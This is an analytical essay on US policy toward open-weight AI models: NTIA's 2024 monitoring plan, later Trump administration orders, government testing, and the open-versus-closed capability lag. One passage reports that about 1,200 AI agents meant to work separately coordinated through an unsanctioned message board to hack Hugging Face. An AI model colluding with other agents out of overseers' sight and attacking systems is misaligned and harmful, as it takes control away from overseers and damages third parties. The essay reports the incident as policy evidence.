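NTIA's first premise was that no model gave more help with weapons than the internet did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic did this as a precaution and had not shown that the model gave such help. Still, a leading developer was no longer willing to affirm NTIA's premise, and NTIA itself regarded closed models as a guide to what open ones would later do.

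NTIA also assumed that AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions, could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks by themselves. It called the evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative" risk in an endnote and said it could not usefully discuss the subject further. NTIA therefore did almost no analysis of one of the three dangers named in the order's definition.

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. METR's own report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), describes how agents used the board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, over several days. The incident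 shows that agents can pursue a complicated goal together without permission, but not what open models can do, because these agents ran on OpenAI's closed models. If an open model had similar abilities, users could also remove its safeguards and give it more freedom to act, a difficulty NTIA had identified in the same endnote.

NTIA's remaining premise was American leadership. It wrote in 2024 that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. By spring 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models (Hugging Face, 2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reported that developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhang (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, gave Hugging Face's figures for six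 months of downloads: more than 3 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's.

Downloads measure popularity rather than ability, and most go to very small models. Hugging Face's study of the first seven months of 2026 offers better evidence about the most advanced models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on the study, the largest Chinese open model released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of the seven months, no original American model reached 130 billion. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were adapted from Chinese models, including some that chip companies had converted for their own hardware. Size is only a rough guide to ability, as Llama 3 8B had shown, but American developers' reliance on Chinese models is hard to reconcile with an American lead.

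In 2024 NTIA hoped that foreign developers would build on American models, but by 2026 developers in the United States were using Chinese models as the basis for their own work. Chinese laboratories now have less need of American weights, which weakens one argument for restricting them. A restriction would also do less to prevent misuse, because someone who could not get a dangerous American model might download a Chinese one instead.

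## The plan to monitor open models and the change of administration

In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models while preparing to act. It had compared this policy with restricting the release of weights and with accepting and promoting openness.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

The *Policy Approaches* chapter of NTIA's open-weights report covered many possible restrictions, including a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, licences and compulsory release in stages. Withholding a model trained on biological data might make it harder to build a biological weapon, and withholding the most advanced weights might prevent a rival government from using them to speed up its research. But outside researchers could not then examine those models, and the danger would remain if other countries released similar ones.

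To promote openness, the government could do nothing and rely on companies and researchers to find the risks, or it could support open models through subsidies and government purchasing. This approach would place the least burden on developers, and NTIA thought it might help university researchers, who had fallen behind private companies in AI. But the government would learn less about new risks and be less able to respond to them. A model that created new biological or cyber threats could reach anyone "from foreign nations to amateur technologists".

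Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and let it deal with specific dangers without losing the benefits of open models. It would also be expensive. Companies would bear some of the cost and might have to disclose trade secrets. NTIA warned that a badly run programme could use up public money without reducing the risks much.

NTIA chose to monitor open models, but it left open the option of restricting some future classes of weights. It also recommended subsidies for open models, such as the proposed national research resource for AI. Monitoring makes sense only if the government can recognise a dangerous ability before it appears in an open model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

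### How monitoring would work

NTIA wanted the government to begin by collecting evidence: standardising tests and audits of AI models, doing its own research and supporting outside studies. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to track, set a threshold for each one, and list possible responses in advance. An indicator could be technical, such as how well AI agents can manipulate the world around them, or social, such as how easily people can buy a material needed for a weapon.

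Much of the testing would be on closed models, as an early warning about open ones. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time open models take to match a new ability in closed models. Suppose a closed model can break into hospital networks in January and open models can do the same by June. The government then has five months to decide on a response and hospitals have the same time to fix their systems. A restriction that began in July would do little good, because people would already have the weights.

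Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA wanted social scientists and lawyers to take part alongside engineers, since the harm from a model depends on how people use it, and the law limits how the government can respond.

NTIA wanted officials to consider acting when the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Crossing a threshold would not automatically lead to a restriction, and NTIA expected that the best response would often leave the weights unrestricted. If a model helped people make dangerous objects, the government could control the materials. If criminals used it to write phishing emails, better email filters might help. The strongest measures were to require a licence before release, to let the public use a model only through a hosted service, or to forbid public access. NTIA said that such restrictions should require significant evidence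 of risk.

NTIA suggested that the government might already have some of these powers under export-control law, but it did not examine the legal question in detail. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that such controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

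### A sample decision

In an appendix, NTIA showed how officials might decide what to do about the risk that AI could help someone inside the United States make a weapon. The two indicators were how much scientific training the person would need and how hard it would be to get the materials.

The table below shows the responses NTIA listed for each combination. "Models" means restricting certain classes of models, both open and closed. "Materials" means restricting access to the materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data, such as biological data.

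| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Nothing |
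| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose tests show that someone with a master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal limits. The government should then consider restricting the models or the materials. If it regulated the materials heavily, the case would move to the bottom row, where no further action is listed. But if a later model could guide an adult with no scientific training, restricting models would be the only response left.

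NTIA offered the table as an illustration and sensibly left the actual thresholds to experts on each risk. But it also left them the hardest choice, which was whether to restrict a model or restrict a chemical. In seven of the 16 combinations, officials could pick any of the three responses, and NTIA gave no rule for making that choice.

### What the plan lacked

NTIA admitted that the government "does not currently have the capacity" to monitor many of the risks from foundation models or respond to them effectively. Building that capacity was a large part of its recommendation, but NTIA did not estimate the cost or name an agency to run the plan. The obvious candidate was the National Institute of Standards and Technology's US AI Safety Institute, which planned to test leading models before and after release. NTIA did not propose that the institute or anyone else decide when a model had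 crossed a threshold.

NTIA could not settle these matters by itself, because the White House or Congress had to adopt the plan. When NTIA published it, President Biden had less than six months left in office.

### Davidson's departure and Trump's orders

In a farewell post published on NTIA's website on 7 January 2025, Davidson wrote that no issue in technology policy was more pressing than how governments respond to AI, and that both open weights and AI accountability would "need a lot of work in the years to come". He repeated the call for active monitoring but did not mention any agency that had taken it up.

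Davidson expected to finish at NTIA the following week. On 20 January President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. NTIA's report was only advice, so there were no restrictions on open weights to repeal. But Biden's order had also started a drive to recruit AI specialists to the government. NTIA had wanted that recruitment to continue because monitoring depended on such staff.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new AI action plan and a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its position on open weights was closest to the policy of promoting openness. The administration left decisions about release to developers and wanted startups and academics to have better access to computing power. The plan assigned NTIA to bring people together to encourage small and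 medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

The administration also kept some of the monitoring policy. It wanted the government to test the most advanced models for national security risks, and it wanted federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. This screening is a control on materials, like the one in NTIA's table. But the action plan set out no process for deciding when to restrict open weights, an option NTIA had deliberately preserved.

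In December 2025 Trump gave NTIA a more forceful role through its broadband grants. He directed the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, to make states ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money if they had AI laws that the administration considered onerous. Although NTIA had argued under Davidson that some AI rules should be compulsory, the administration now wanted to use the agency's grants to discourage states from making such rules.

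### Who tests models now

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests both open and closed models. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did.

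CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to release as an open-weight model by 27 July. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model performed far below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. Testing a model before its weights are public is close to what NTIA had recommended. But if the results had been alarming, US officials would have had no obvious way to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights, though they could have warned defenders.

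Under an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks for advanced models, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Companies can choose to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order disclaims any intention to create a mandatory licensing system, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

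In August the White House showed AI companies its framework for these reviews, which exempts American open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the government might review open models later if their abilities improved sharply. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

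Reviewing closed models fits NTIA's idea of an early warning, but exempting open models departs from its advice that the government decide which models need testing before developers release the weights, and publish the results where possible. The exemption may matter little while American open models trail the closed models under review, but it would matter more if a developer released an open model trained specifically for cyberattacks.

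Officials have also looked for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising a report by Axios, describes discussions of cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had not done so by mid-October 2026.

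American companies have mostly argued against restrictions. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged policymakers to support open weights, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Hedlin wants the government to go further and make the development of safer open models a national priority.

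### How long the runway is

By the newest estimate, the best open model is about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared models on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The measured lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

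Other tests give longer lags. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for general ability in May 2026, but at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, to be about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so the private benchmarks may be a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar tasks.

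The gap between open and closed models has been narrowing in cyber. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, whereas open models had lagged by six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

Even the longer estimates leave the government little time. NTIA took nine months to produce its open-weights report, which only gave advice. If officials noticed a danger on the day a closed model came out and then took nine months to act, an open model would probably have caught up. Early access under the June 2026 order could give them up to 30 more days, though this would help most if they had already agreed on thresholds and responses, as NTIA had recommended.

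Defenders also need the time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may be one reason for the short lag. Zhou wrote that by October 2026 allegations of large-scale distillation had raised concern that the United States would put Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List. That month Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. The 32 companies and groups that defended open weights in July had called distillation a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate uses with unlawful ones.

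If developers of open models rely on distillation, releasing a closed model shortens the time the government has to prepare, because those developers can start training on the model's answers at once. That makes testing before release more valuable. It also means that a company that blocks distillation gives the government more time while protecting its own business.

How much time is uncertain. Anthropic introduced new defences in October, including limits on how users can edit past conversations, according to Zhou. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the next month with a lag of 64 days, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 at its release. That is weak evidence against the defences, because Moonshot had probably done most of the training before they took effect.

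Distillation may also affect some abilities more than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. This is plausible, since a model trained on another model's answers would learn little about requests that model refuses. If so, an average lag across all abilities could mislead officials about the dangers NTIA wanted them to track, and they would need to measure the runway for each danger separately.
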